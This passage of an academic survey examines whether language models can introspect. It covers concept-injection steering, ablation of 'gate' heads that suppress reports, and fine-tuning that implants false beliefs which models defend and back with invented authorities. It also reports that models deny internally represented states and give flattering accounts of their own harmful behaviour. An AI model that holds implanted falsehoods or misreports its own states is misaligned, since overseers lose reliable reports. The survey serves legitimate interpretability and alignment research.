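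They are right not to treat the confusion as proof that the models can't introspect, because a thinker can know what it is thinking without knowing where the thought came from. People humming a tune often can't say whether they heard it in a shop. The same is true of beliefs. The students could report their new opinion but not how recently they had formed it. But the confusion does undermine the claim that these models specifically detect interventions on their activations.

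The philosopher Derek Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026) is the broadest re-examination so far. Shiller reproduced existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how well several explanations that don't involve introspection could account for the results. He also studied how accurate answers relate to a model's tendency to deny having mental states because it is an AI. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, which weakens the case for it. The most promising models belong to companies that don't let outsiders steer them. Since open models produce similar results for other reasons, Shiller thinks researchers inside those companies now have to show that their models are different.

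### Training a model to detect steering

A model that rarely notices injections might have no means of detecting them, or might never have been trained to. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models on 500 concepts, including some trials with no injection and others with only random noise, then tested the models on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 7.9% of injections before training. After training, it detected 95.5% and named 71.2% of the concepts. None of the seven trained models reported an injection on trials without one.

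They expected this to be easy to learn, for a mathematical reason. Activations vary from one prompt to the next even without steering. If Σ describes this ordinary variation, the ease of detecting a vector v added at strength α depends on

α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v).

The square root is large when v points in a direction where activations rarely vary, so even a small push stands out. The best possible detector then compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, which a network can easily do. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was close to zero at strengths below 1 and above 90% at a strength of 2.

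The trained detectors also worked on only a narrow range of vectors. When Rivera and Africa calculated the vectors in other ways but kept their size the same, the model detected those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the ones it had trained on, and almost none of the rest. So training gave the model a new ability to detect one kind of signal, rather than the general sense of something unusual that Lederman and Mahowald describe.

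For an inner-sense theorist, the result proves that a language model can acquire a reliable detector for some of its states, and that the model can otherwise work well without it. The result does not show whether models already have such a detector for their beliefs. Training a model to have one can also damage its other abilities. Gemma's score on a test of primary-school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. A model this damaged might no longer satisfy Shoemaker's rationality proviso, so researchers who train self-knowledge into a model should check what else they have changed.

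### Steering towards a different answer

Rivera and Africa also used steering to make models answer factual questions wrongly, which is closer to changing a belief. They took 150 questions, paired each right answer with a plausible wrong one, and calculated a vector for the wrong answer. All five models they tested gave the intended wrong answer more often after being trained to detect injections, although this training might be expected to help them discount it. The rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% for Gemma and from 21.2% to 34.8% for Qwen 2.5 32B.

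Part of the explanation is that strong steering made the original models too incoherent to answer. The trained models remained fluent but often gave the wrong answer. The result shows that a model may be able to report steering but unable to resist it. It doesn't show that a model knew it was being steered when it answered, because these trials included no question about that. They also didn't include the question "Do you believe that?" or test whether the wrong answer carried over to inferences and choices, so a single steered answer could be a slip of the tongue rather than an expression of belief.

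Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues did ask models about the strength of competing beliefs, in the experiment on France's capital. Their labels came from a measure called belief dominance, the strength with which the activations favour each answer, and a simple probe predicted these labels better than the models did. In a further experiment, which Singh and colleagues describe, they injected a vector for the false answer. The models' estimates of Rome's dominance went up and those of Paris's went down, as one would expect from a thinker that knows its beliefs.

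This appears to be the predicted rise of s with b. Singh and colleagues object that a model could estimate both quantities from the names alone, perhaps because well-known names are harder to displace. Injecting "Rome" would disturb that calculation whether or not the model had access to the state of the contest. Since an outsider could make the same kind of estimate, a self-blind model could show the same shift.

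The shift in belief dominance doesn't show that a model came to believe that Rome is the capital, because belief dominance is only a reading of activations and the false claim was in the prompt.

Other evidence that models can read their own activations has a similar weakness. Ji-An and colleagues showed Llama models short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with a label calculated from the model's own activations. The models learned to predict the labels of new descriptions. But some labels came from a probe for moral wrongness, so a model could predict them by judging the actions. Singh and colleagues retrained the probe on randomly shuffled moral labels. The new labels still reflected a real direction in the activations, but one unrelated to morality, and the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. Ji-An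 and colleagues had also based labels on the directions in which the activations varied most. A classifier that saw only the initial word vectors predicted these labels at least as accurately as the models did.

Reports of confidence may be better to study, because a degree of confidence is part of the belief itself. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would get a multiple-choice question right before answering it. On questions similar to the training material, the predictions tracked the models' accuracy. On other subjects, they tracked how concentrated the model's answers were, so a model that would put 95% of its probability on one wrong option reported high confidence.

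That fails as a warning system for errors but looks rather good as self-knowledge, since a thinker who is firmly convinced of a falsehood and reports being sure has described its own mind correctly. But Yax and colleagues trained the reports and didn't steer the models, and the wording of a question may already indicate how firmly a model will answer. An experimenter could steer a model from an even split between two answers to near certainty about one of them, without changing the question. If the model's reported confidence rose to match, while its estimate of another system's confidence didn't change, that would count against self-blindness. The experimenter would also need to show that vectors that make the model sound assured in general leave the report unchanged, because otherwise the rise might only reflect a change in tone.

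### From an injected concept to a belief

Detecting an injected concept counts against the strongest form of the self-blindness hypothesis, that a model's internal states affect its self-reports only through public text. In Lindsey's successful trials, Opus 4.1 answered yes before it had written anything about the concept, and without an injection it always answered no. A matched observer with the same prompt couldn't have told the trials apart. Even a mechanism that only registers unusual activity is a causal route from internal states to self-reports. This evidence is weaker for open models than for Claude because of the results of controls for a tendency to agree.

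These results do not rule out the narrower claim that models are blind to their *beliefs*. "I notice a thought about oceans" ascribes a passing state, while "I believe that the oceans are salty" ascribes a commitment that can be true or false and that guides inferences and choices. A thinker might be able to make either kind of judgement without being able to make the other. For the same reason, the 80% of injections that Opus 4.1 failed to report correctly do not count against Shoemaker's account, since he never held that people must notice everything that passes through their minds.

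These results support inner-sense theories less than their proponents might hope. When a copying mechanism like Nichols and Stich's responds at all, it should normally get the content right, so it should not report hundreds of different concepts as apples. The open models seem instead to have a mechanism that detects an injected concept without reliably identifying it. However, injection is an unnatural way to produce a thought, and a mechanism that copies ordinary thoughts might not work on injected ones.

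An alarm of this kind would also be of little use for knowing what one believes, because activations that carry settled beliefs are part of normal operation. To a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F, that claim is no more unusual than "Paris is in France". To tell one belief from another, a mechanism has to respond to whether the figure is 450 or 350, and it cannot do this if it only detects that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

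## What happens when the pathways behind self-reports are disabled

Steering gives a model a new state, which it may or may not report, whereas ablation starts with a state the model already reports. The researcher disables part of the pathway from that state to the report, then checks what else the model has lost. If the cake model stopped saying that it believes cakes bake at 450°F but still wrote that temperature into its oven code, it might have kept the belief but lost its knowledge of it, which Shoemaker's thesis rules out. But it might also still judge that it has the belief and have lost only a way of saying so.

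### What each account allows

The predictions use four scores. As in the steering experiment, b is how often the cake model relies on 450°F, and s is how often it ascribes that belief to itself. The third, r, is its score on reasoning problems about other subjects, and the fourth, o, is its accuracy in working out what other people believe, including their false beliefs.

| | When disabling a component can lower s |
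|---|---|
| Inner sense | When the component belongs to the detector. The scores b, r and o can all stay as they were. |
| Constitutive view | Only when b, r or o falls as well. |
| Self-blindness | Only when the component supplies public evidence about the model or serves inference about minds in general. |

The inner-sense view is compatible with a selective loss of self-knowledge but doesn't require one, since the detector might be spread through the network or transparency might serve as a backup. Failing to find a component whose removal causes such a loss is therefore only weak evidence against the view.

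The constitutive view makes a stricter prediction, but it is hard to test because almost any ablation does some general damage. If s fell by 80 points and r by 3, a defender of Shoemaker could attribute the fall in s to the fall in r. The researcher could reply by finding another ablation that lowers r by at least 3 points without lowering s.

If the model is self-blind, it works out its own beliefs by the same inferences it applies to everyone else, so s and o should normally fall together. A possible exception is a component that stores what AI assistants typically believe, as part of the model's learned character. Disabling it could lower s without affecting o, even if the model had never had a detector. But such a component would support only self-reports that fit the character, which probably excludes a reported belief that cakes should be baked at 450°F, since few documents attribute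 that belief to AI assistants.

If ablation removed a model's self-ascriptions but left its beliefs intact, that would not prove that a detector had produced the self-ascriptions. If Byrne is right that people infer "I believe that p" from p, the ablation may have disabled that inference. Under either explanation, the model would still have the belief without the self-ascription, which Shoemaker denies is possible.

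### Losing the words

Researchers usually estimate s from what a model says about itself. That can mislead them here, because a model that doesn't report a belief may still ascribe it to itself. A witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement may refuse to say what she believed, even though she knows what it was. Similarly, a chatbot may learn in training to answer that, as an AI, it has no beliefs, whether or not it ascribes beliefs to itself.

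```
inner sense:        belief ---(1)---> self-ascription ---(2)---> words

constitutive view:  belief that includes the
                    self-ascription ---------------------(2)---> words
```

An ablation can remove a model's self-ascription of a belief or only the expression of that self-ascription, and the model's denials are the same in both cases. On the constitutive view, no separate pathway leads from a belief to its self-ascription, so an ablation that spares belief, rationality and concepts can only have removed the expression.

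To tell whether an ablation has removed a model's self-ascription of a belief or only the words for it, a researcher needs an effect of the self-ascription other than saying "I believe that p". Suppose a bakery tells its AI assistants that any assistant that believes cakes bake at 450°F must pass baking questions to a colleague. To comply, a model with that belief has to recognise that the description fits it. If it passes the questions on while denying that it has the belief, the ablation has probably removed only the words. If it answers the questions itself and writes 450°F into the recipes, the case that it has lost the self-ascription is much stronger.

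This distinction also gives Shoemaker's defenders an easy way to avoid refutation, since they could describe every loss as only a loss of words. To prevent this, they would have to say before the experiment which effects of a self-ascription should survive.

### A signal behind a denial

Models can deny something that their activations represent. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied this in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, using nine concepts such as cats, death and programming. They injected a concept while the model processed the opening messages, which had the same wording in every trial, then stopped injecting and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. A language model stores vectors for the tokens it has already processed, and attention uses them when the model processes later tokens. Because the wording was the same and the injection had ended, only these stored vectors could carry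 information about the injection.

When the researchers explained the experiment and asked the question, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, so almost all of the model's answers would have been denials. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how information from earlier activations can reach later ones. It also included the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a statement that the model was wrong to think it couldn't introspect. The probability of "yes" was then 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. A self-blind model might well say "yes" more often after reading such a document, but the increase would be the same with or without an injection.

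The researchers used the *logit lens* to find where the signal disappears. This method converts an intermediate layer's vector into token probabilities as if it were from the last layer. The model has 64 layers, and the injections covered layers 21 to 42. Trials with and without an injection began to differ at around layer 48. The difference was largest between layers 58 and 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%. The difference then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

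A loss of expression might look like this inside the network. But a "yes" in the logit lens is not yet a judgement, and neither was the wider logit gap for valid conclusions in the model that always answered YES. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not disable any components to find out what weakens the signal. They also say that none of their results requires a second-order process, since the injected representation may just persist in the stored vectors and influence later answers.

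Whatever persists carries some information about the concept. In another test, the model had to choose the injected concept by number from a shuffled list of nine. A tendency to say "death" doesn't make the digit 5 more likely, so steering alone can't easily explain a correct choice. Perfect choices would carry log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits. Readings from layer 62 carried 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it. The results varied widely between concepts. With the document, the reading favoured the injected concept 99.7% of the time for "programming" but only 0.2% of the time for "bread". It also favoured "programming" in many trials where a different concept was injected.

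The wording of the prompt had large and odd effects. When the question was only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, accuracy was highest (84%) with a page of meaningless filler text in the prompt. The informative document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B to its effect on Qwen. With it, Llama reported an injection in 97% of trials without one, and accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%. Injections also shifted Qwen's answers to confusing questions such as "Do snakes have eyelids?" by up to 25.8 percentage points, so not every shift towards "yes" is a sign of self-knowledge. If a model denies an injection after a component is disabled, researchers should therefore try several prompts before concluding that disabling it changed more than how the model answers.

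### A default answer of "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced part of the route from an injection to a report of it. They injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer open model from Google, and, like Lederman and Mahowald, scored detection and identification separately. To measure identification alone, they began the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model finish it. They call the rate of correct completions *forced identification*.

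The researchers first replaced each component's output with its average from trials without an injection. This made little difference for the attention components. For the feed-forward network in layer 45, it lowered the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any component. That network was also the only component whose activations significantly increased how often the model reported an injection when they were copied from a run with an injection into one without.

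Macar and colleagues used *transcoders* to see what happens inside such networks. A transcoder stands in for a feed-forward network and reproduces its output from a large number of *features*, many of which respond to one recognisable kind of input. Two groups of features mattered. In the diagram, the bar marks suppression.

```
injected concept ---> evidence carriers ---| gates ---> "no"
```

*Gate* features make the model more likely to answer "no". The most important one is most active without an injection and becomes less active as an injection grows stronger, whether researchers add or subtract the concept vector. *Evidence carriers* sit mostly in earlier layers and become more active as the injection grows stronger. There are hundreds of thousands, each sensitive to only some kinds of injection. An injection of "granite", for example, activates one that otherwise responds to geological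 terms. Others respond to interjections and informal changes of subject. Disabling the carriers roughly doubled the main gate's activation, which shows that they had been suppressing it. Disabling a small number of them had only a modest effect on detection.

In injected trials, the main experiment reset the gates to the values they have without an injection, which restored the default "no". Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, while forced identification fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. In the reverse experiment, copying gate values from injected trials into ordinary ones made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials that had none. Disabling the 200 features that most strongly promote "yes" had no meaningful effect on detection. Whether the model reports an injection therefore seems to depend largely on whether the default "no" is removed.

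The 46.2% doesn't show that the model still knew about the injection and had lost only the ability to say so, because steering alone can supply the right word. Macar and colleagues regard identification as the less interesting ability for this reason. So neither the correct completions nor the denials settle whether a self-ascription survived.

Another of their experiments is better evidence that models fail to report things they have registered. They trained a single vector to improve the model's reports and added it to the model's activations on every trial. On 100 concepts not used in training, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, and the model still never reported an injection on trials without one. Because the vector was always the same, it carried no information about which trials contained an injection. That information must have come from the rest of the network, which was already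 processing the injections but usually answering "no". Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector mainly makes the model more assertive in its reports, without changing the underlying mechanism. They also present evidence that the refusal habits models acquire in training suppress such reports.

The gating depends on training too. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, and the characteristic pattern in the main gate was much weaker. The researchers found out when the change occurs by testing OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. After learning to imitate good answers, the model was still no better at telling injected trials from ordinary ones. The ability appeared after *preference training*, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one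 more likely relative to the worse one. The detection rate then exceeded the false-alarm rate by 9.8 percentage points.

The kind of training mattered more than its subject matter. When Macar and colleagues repeated the preference training themselves, they could leave out any subject area and the model still learned to detect injections. Training on the better answers alone didn't produce this ability, and swapping the better and worse answers made the model report injections more often on trials without one than on trials with one.

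An inner-sense theorist might argue that this circuit contains a detector. It responds to an internal state, affects a report about that state, and largely differs from the mechanism that names the concept. In these respects, it resembles the separate second-order process that Singh and colleagues require. But many of the gate features also respond to text just before or within negative answers to questions. They may belong to the machinery for answering "no" in general, in which case the circuit controls an answer about the model's state without representing the state as the model's own. The conversation's format also matters, since the model reported injections that hadn't happened when the researchers recast the exchange as a story or as a dialogue between two people called Alice and Bob.

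### Whether something changed, and where

Transcoders only approximate the network they stand in for, and Macar and colleagues relied on another language model to judge the answers. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. Their prompt lists ten labelled words. In each trial, they kept the text the same and either injected a concept vector at one of the words or made no change. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They scored only the first token, by comparing the logits of the eleven permitted answers, so the model couldn't draw on anything it had written. In September 2026 they reported results for models from three families, with digits, letters or number words as labels, in order or shuffled.

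This task makes two simple explanations less likely. As with the numbered list in the Qwen experiment, steering doesn't directly supply the right answer. An oddity in the text isn't enough either, because when the researchers left the activations alone and replaced one of the ten words with the concept word, the models almost never picked it out more often than chance.

The researchers then looked for the *attention heads* responsible. Each attention component contains several heads, and each head takes information from some earlier tokens more than others. In middle layers, they found sets of 32 *gate heads* that affect whether the model reports any position at all. In a later layer, they found one or two *router heads* that affect which position it reports. They tested both kinds of head by activation patching at the last token of the prompt.

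| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right position (chance: 10%) | 54.5% | 44.3% | 66.0% |
| Answers "none" when there was no injection | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |
| Answers "none" after an injection | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| The same, with gate heads reset to their values without an injection | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| The same, with gate heads reset and router heads copied from an injected run | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |

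In the last row, the router heads carried a position, yet the models still mostly answered "none". In a further test, Zou and colleagues copied gate heads from a run with an injection at one word, and router heads from a run with an injection at another, into a run with no injection. The models named the router heads' word in 38 to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3 to 5%. Information about where a change occurred can be present in a model that reports no change. Zou and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that the models represent the change internally and that a separate step controls whether they report it.

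That would be a loss of expression, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The router heads could be pointing at an unusual place without the model judging that anything happened there, as a person's eyes can turn towards a flicker they haven't consciously noticed. The researchers varied the labels for the ten positions, but "none" was always the word for no change, so the gate heads might control a judgement about the model's state or just how readily the model says "none".

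The success rates come from favourable cases. For each model, the researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best, then the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately. With random vectors of the same size, the three models' accuracy was only 0.8%, 6.7% and 0%. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a generic mechanism that responds to any large disturbance. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since they selected the concepts for success but didn't select the random vectors. It does show that a disturbance's size alone isn't enough for the models to succeed.

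They also examined why the gate heads respond to some concepts more than others. A head compares a *query* vector q, computed at the current token, with a *key* vector k for each earlier token. If an injection changes the key by Δk, and the query stays the same, the attention score changes by

Δk · q / √d = |Δk| |q| cos θ / √d,

where d is the length of the vectors and θ is the angle between Δk and q. The change in the score therefore depends on the size of the disturbance and on how closely it lines up with what the head is looking for. For concepts that the models located well, the main part of the change in the keys was 1.08 to 1.22 times as large as for concepts they located badly, but its projection onto the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. So alignment appears to matter more than size. An inner-sense theorist could expect this, because a detector tuned to some directions would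 miss even a large change in another.

### The representations that a model can put into words

For Shoemaker, a belief is available when a person is poised to assent to it and to use it as a premise. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that these two abilities depend on much the same representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to global workspace theory, a theory in neuroscience that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once, including speech and deliberate reasoning.

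They looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words, even if it doesn't do so. If h is the vector at some token in layer ℓ, and h_final is the last layer's vector at the same or a later token, they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

over a thousand prompts. This matrix describes how a small change in the activation would typically alter what the model goes on to say. From it they derived a direction for each token in the vocabulary. At any moment, about 25 of these directions are noticeably active in the middle layers. Together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

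The researchers split concept vectors into a small part made up of these directions and a remainder with about 93% of the variation. When they injected the small part, the model reported the concept nearly as often as when they injected the concept's own word direction. The remainder produced few reports, even at several times the strength. A network can therefore contain much information about a concept that it can't report.

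Another experiment compared reporting with other uses of the same information. While Sonnet read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". Asked for the passage's language, Sonnet answered French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when the passage contained a French sentence. Across eight passages, the swap nearly always changed the model's reports and inferences, but it had little effect on continuing the text or detecting a sentence in another language.

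This fits the constitutive diagram, in which one state S produces both inferences and answers. It fits an inner-sense account equally well if the detector reads from the same representations that reasoning uses. The experiment also did not require a self-ascription, because "What language is this passage in?" is a question about the passage.

A similar experiment shows that a model's answers can conflict with its behaviour. Sonnet could continue a text and break the lines at roughly the right width, which requires some record of line length. The researchers swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. This changed Sonnet's answer about the line length from 46 to 65, but did not move its line breaks when it only had to continue the text. The result resembles Parrott's man, who says that his neighbourhood is safe but still looks over his shoulder.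 However, the conflict is between two uses of information about a line of text, and Sonnet's answer was not about its own beliefs, so this is not the failure of self-knowledge that Shoemaker considered impossible.

### Whether belief and reasoning survive

Gurnee and colleagues also came closest to producing a selective loss. They identified the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that do most to pass the reportable representations from one token to later ones, and set their outputs to zero. Sonnet then reported injected concepts 9% of the time, down from 54%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce the rate. On ordinary documents, disabling the selected heads changed the model's first choice for the next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

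Most of the model's processing was therefore undisturbed, but its reasoning may still have been impaired. In a broader ablation, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active reportable directions at each token, across a range of layers. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text and judge whether a sentence was grammatical, and it did as well as before on multiple-choice questions. Its next-token predictions on ordinary documents also held up fairly well. But under the strongest version of the ablation, its accuracy fell to near zero on questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. A model can thus lose much of its ability to reason silently and still read and write ordinary text, so agreement at 95% of positions doesn't rule out a serious loss of the rationality that Shoemaker's proviso requires.

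A moderate version of this ablation also tested how the model described other minds. Sonnet normally used the language of experience when asked about its own stream of consciousness, but after the ablation its account became detached and mechanical. Its descriptions of other people's experiences changed in the same way. For example, when asked what someone was going through after opening a letter from a friend they hadn't heard from in years, it still gave details, but its answer read more like a log of events. The ablation affected descriptions of minds in general, with no special effect on self-description. The self-blindness account predicts this result, but defenders of the constitutive view can also explain it as damage to mental concepts. However, the style in which a model writes about experience is a poor proxy for o, which concerns what other people believe.

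The other two ablations provide even less evidence about the proviso. Macar and colleagues measured detection and naming when they reset the gates, while Zou and colleagues measured which of eleven answers the model gave. Neither set of scores measures whether the model could still solve an unrelated problem or work out that a baker was wrong about her oven. Forced identification dropped only slightly in Gemma, which makes a general collapse unlikely, but finishing a sentence with a word that is already active takes little reasoning.

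Like most of the steering experiments, these ablations concern injected concepts rather than beliefs. To test Shoemaker's thesis, a researcher would have to first implant a belief and then confirm that it still guides inferences and choices after the ablation.

The known gates may not be involved in reports of belief. They respond to unusual activity, which a settled belief doesn't produce, and when they are at rest the model answers "no". Questions about beliefs have no single default answer, since the cake model should answer "yes" when asked whether it believes 450°F is correct and "no" when asked about 350°F. Resetting the gates might not change either answer.

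## Fine-tuning that moves beliefs and self-reports apart

Unlike steering and ablation, fine-tuning changes a model permanently, so the researcher can test the changed model in any number of new conversations. If fine-tuning on documents about ovens changes the cake model's belief, without any training on self-reports, the three accounts differ on whether its self-reports should change too.

### Training that changes only the belief

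As before, b is how often the model relies on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, and s is how often it says it believes that claim. On the constitutive view, s should rise with b, even without training on self-reports. Suppose the model wrote oven code for 450°F but told users that it believed cakes bake at 350°F. Shoemaker's defenders would have to call the self-report insincere, deny that the belief had changed, or argue that training had damaged the model's rationality or its concept of belief.

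The researcher can check whether the new belief is consistent by rewording the questions about ovens, and whether the model can still reason by testing it on other subjects. Insincerity is harder to establish. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) applied several truth probes to open models' denials that they are sentient and found no sign that the models were lying. If a probe classed the cake model's "I believe that cakes bake at 350°F" as false, that would suggest the report was insincere. But a probe trained on statements about the world may not work on statements about the model's own mind.

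On the inner-sense view, s may or may not change when b does. A mechanism that copies beliefs, like Nichols and Stich's, would copy the new belief as readily as the old one. But a detector that has adapted to the network's older knowledge might miss or misread a belief stored in a different form. Using probes, Slocum and colleagues found such differences for all but the most plausible implanted falsehoods, so an inner-sense theorist might expect outdated self-reports mainly about implausible claims. Unfortunately, models also believe those claims least firmly.

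A self-blind model has no access to its new belief until it writes something that depends on that belief, such as a recipe, or until someone tells it about the training. In a new conversation, it should therefore report its old belief. However, it could guess that it shares the beliefs of well-informed assistants, and s would then rise along with b. The researcher could make this guess fail by adding documents that say AI assistants still recommend 350°F. These documents shouldn't disturb ordinary self-knowledge, because someone who reads that most of her colleagues hold the old view has no reason to doubt what she thinks herself. A self-blind model would probably assume it was like the other assistants and say it believed 350°F was right, until it read its own recipes.

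The researcher could also hold the self-report fixed by adding examples in which the model says it believes 350°F. The model might then say so on any of the three accounts, so its report would not distinguish between them. A better test would be whether it passes baking questions to a colleague, as the bakery requires of assistants that believe 450°F. On the constitutive view, the cake model should still pass them on, because it has kept the self-ascription and only learned to deny it. A self-blind model would take its trained statements as evidence that it believed 350°F, and would answer the questions itself. An inner-sense theorist can accept either result, because the training might have changed the detector or only the words.

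### Implanted beliefs under challenge

Slocum and colleagues provide good evidence that training can raise b. They tried to implant 24 false facts, ranging from minor news events to inverse-cube gravity, and compared three methods: fine-tuning on invented documents, a persuasive prompt, and an editing technique that overwrites individual facts in the model's parameters. The edited models rarely applied the new facts to related tasks. The prompted models did, but often abandoned the facts when another model argued against them. The fine-tuned models usually held on to theirs, except for some of the least plausible, and often tried to persuade the other model.

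Slocum and colleagues also told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false, and asked them to answer according to what they actually believed. This made the prompted models much less likely to repeat the false claim, but hardly affected the fine-tuned ones. If the cake model still believed 350°F was correct, and could distinguish that belief from what it had learned to say, it should have answered 350°F. So either it had come to believe 450°F was correct or it couldn't make that distinction. It also seems to have been unable to identify which of its beliefs the training had produced, but none of the three accounts requires a thinker to know where a belief came from.

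Slocum and colleagues also implanted six facts in Qwen3 32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and tried four ways of making it reason for longer. None consistently weakened the implanted beliefs. In one case, the model described 350°F as common advice but still gave 450°F as the best temperature. So an implanted belief can persist alongside the information that others disagree, which is what the documents about other AI assistants would require.

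These tests mostly measure b. They show what the models say about cakes and how they use ovens, but not whether the models ascribe the new belief to themselves, so the tests don't favour any of the three accounts.

Sutradhar and Roger measured both belief and one kind of self-report, what a model says about the source of a claim. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false facts, stating each fact in a tagged part of the prompt before its documents. They then put new false facts in the tag. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of answers showing belief rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

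Part of the increase comes from a change in what the model says about its sources, since the original model usually named the prompt as its source when it went along with a fact. A score that combines the model's use of a claim with its report about that claim can't show whether the two still match.

However, the training changed more than the wording. Sutradhar and Roger searched the middle layers for words such as "wrong" and "mistaken", using a matrix like the one Gurnee and colleagues computed. These words appeared when the original model processed false claims, but much less in the trained model. The trained model also invented authorities to support one false claim and dismissed the true account as outdated. But when challenged, it gave up its beliefs more easily than models each trained on documents about a single fact.

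### Predicting one's own answers

Most research on fine-tuning and self-reports is about preferences and behavioural dispositions, such as a tendency to take risks, rather than beliefs. A model could know that it takes risks without knowing what it believes about ovens, or the reverse.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, studied a very simple disposition, how a model would answer a particular prompt. In one task, the model had to predict the second character of its own continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". In other tasks, it had to predict whether it would give an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Binder and colleagues trained them on 30,000 examples and tested them on other kinds of prompt. Before training,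 GPT-4o's accuracy was 32.6%, about what it would get by always guessing the most common answer. Training raised it to 49.4%.

They then compared each model with an observer that had trained on the same facts about it.

| | Accuracy in predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy in predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model could, so a difference in capability alone doesn't explain the advantage. More data didn't close the gap in a separate test, where GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

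The training examples gave only each model's most likely answer, but the trained models could also estimate how likely their other answers were. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. Ideally, when asked for the second character of its answer, it should predict "a" 70% of the time. On this task, training a model on its own behaviour reduced the average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while training it on another model's behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3.

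Another experiment tested whether a model's self-predictions still match its behaviour after that behaviour changes. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its answers to other prompts too. They gave it no new training in self-prediction, so its only training in that task described its old behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

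A model that relied on what it had learned about its past behaviour should have favoured the old answers. It might have inferred the change from the Claude answers, but Binder and colleagues think another model trained on them would probably not have changed in the same way. They suggest that the model simulates itself by computing "Fuji" internally and then picking out the "u". This resembles transparency, because the model answers a question about itself by doing what it would do anyway. This requires neither a record of its past behaviour nor a detector that reads its states, so the result counts against self-blindness about such answers but does not support inner sense.

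Self-simulation would also explain where the method failed. The trained models could not predict what sentiment they would express in a film review or what they would name the main character in a story, perhaps because a network can hardly compute a whole story before producing its first word. They were also no better than another model at predicting whether they would change an answer when a user gave a hint or asked, "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

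Later comparisons with observers have had mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. Each model predicted these effects no better than the other model did when trained on the same data. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from different families did, even when those outside explainers were stronger.

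Song and colleagues' objection that the observer may be too unlike the model applies to the comparison between families. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives it some support. Models in that study explained their own computations better than other, more capable models did, but explanations of internal features also improved when the explainer was more similar to the model it was explaining. A close relative might therefore have much the same advantage as the model itself. The experiment with the Claude answers is less open to this objection because it compares a model's current behaviour with its own earlier behaviour.

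### Tendencies that appear only across many situations

Each of Binder's questions concerns one answer to one prompt. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models about tendencies that appear only across many prompts, such as how often they abandon correct answers about a school subject when a user objects. They measured nine kinds of behaviour in models from six companies, then compared the measured rates with the models' predictions using a correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

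When Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their own behaviour from a general description of the situation, the predictions had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what the models did. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead predicted each model's behaviour slightly better, at 0.28, and the average of what other models said about themselves predicted it better still, at 0.35. Asking a model about itself mainly made its answers more flattering. From general descriptions, models estimated their own rate of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower, on average, than that of AI agents in general.

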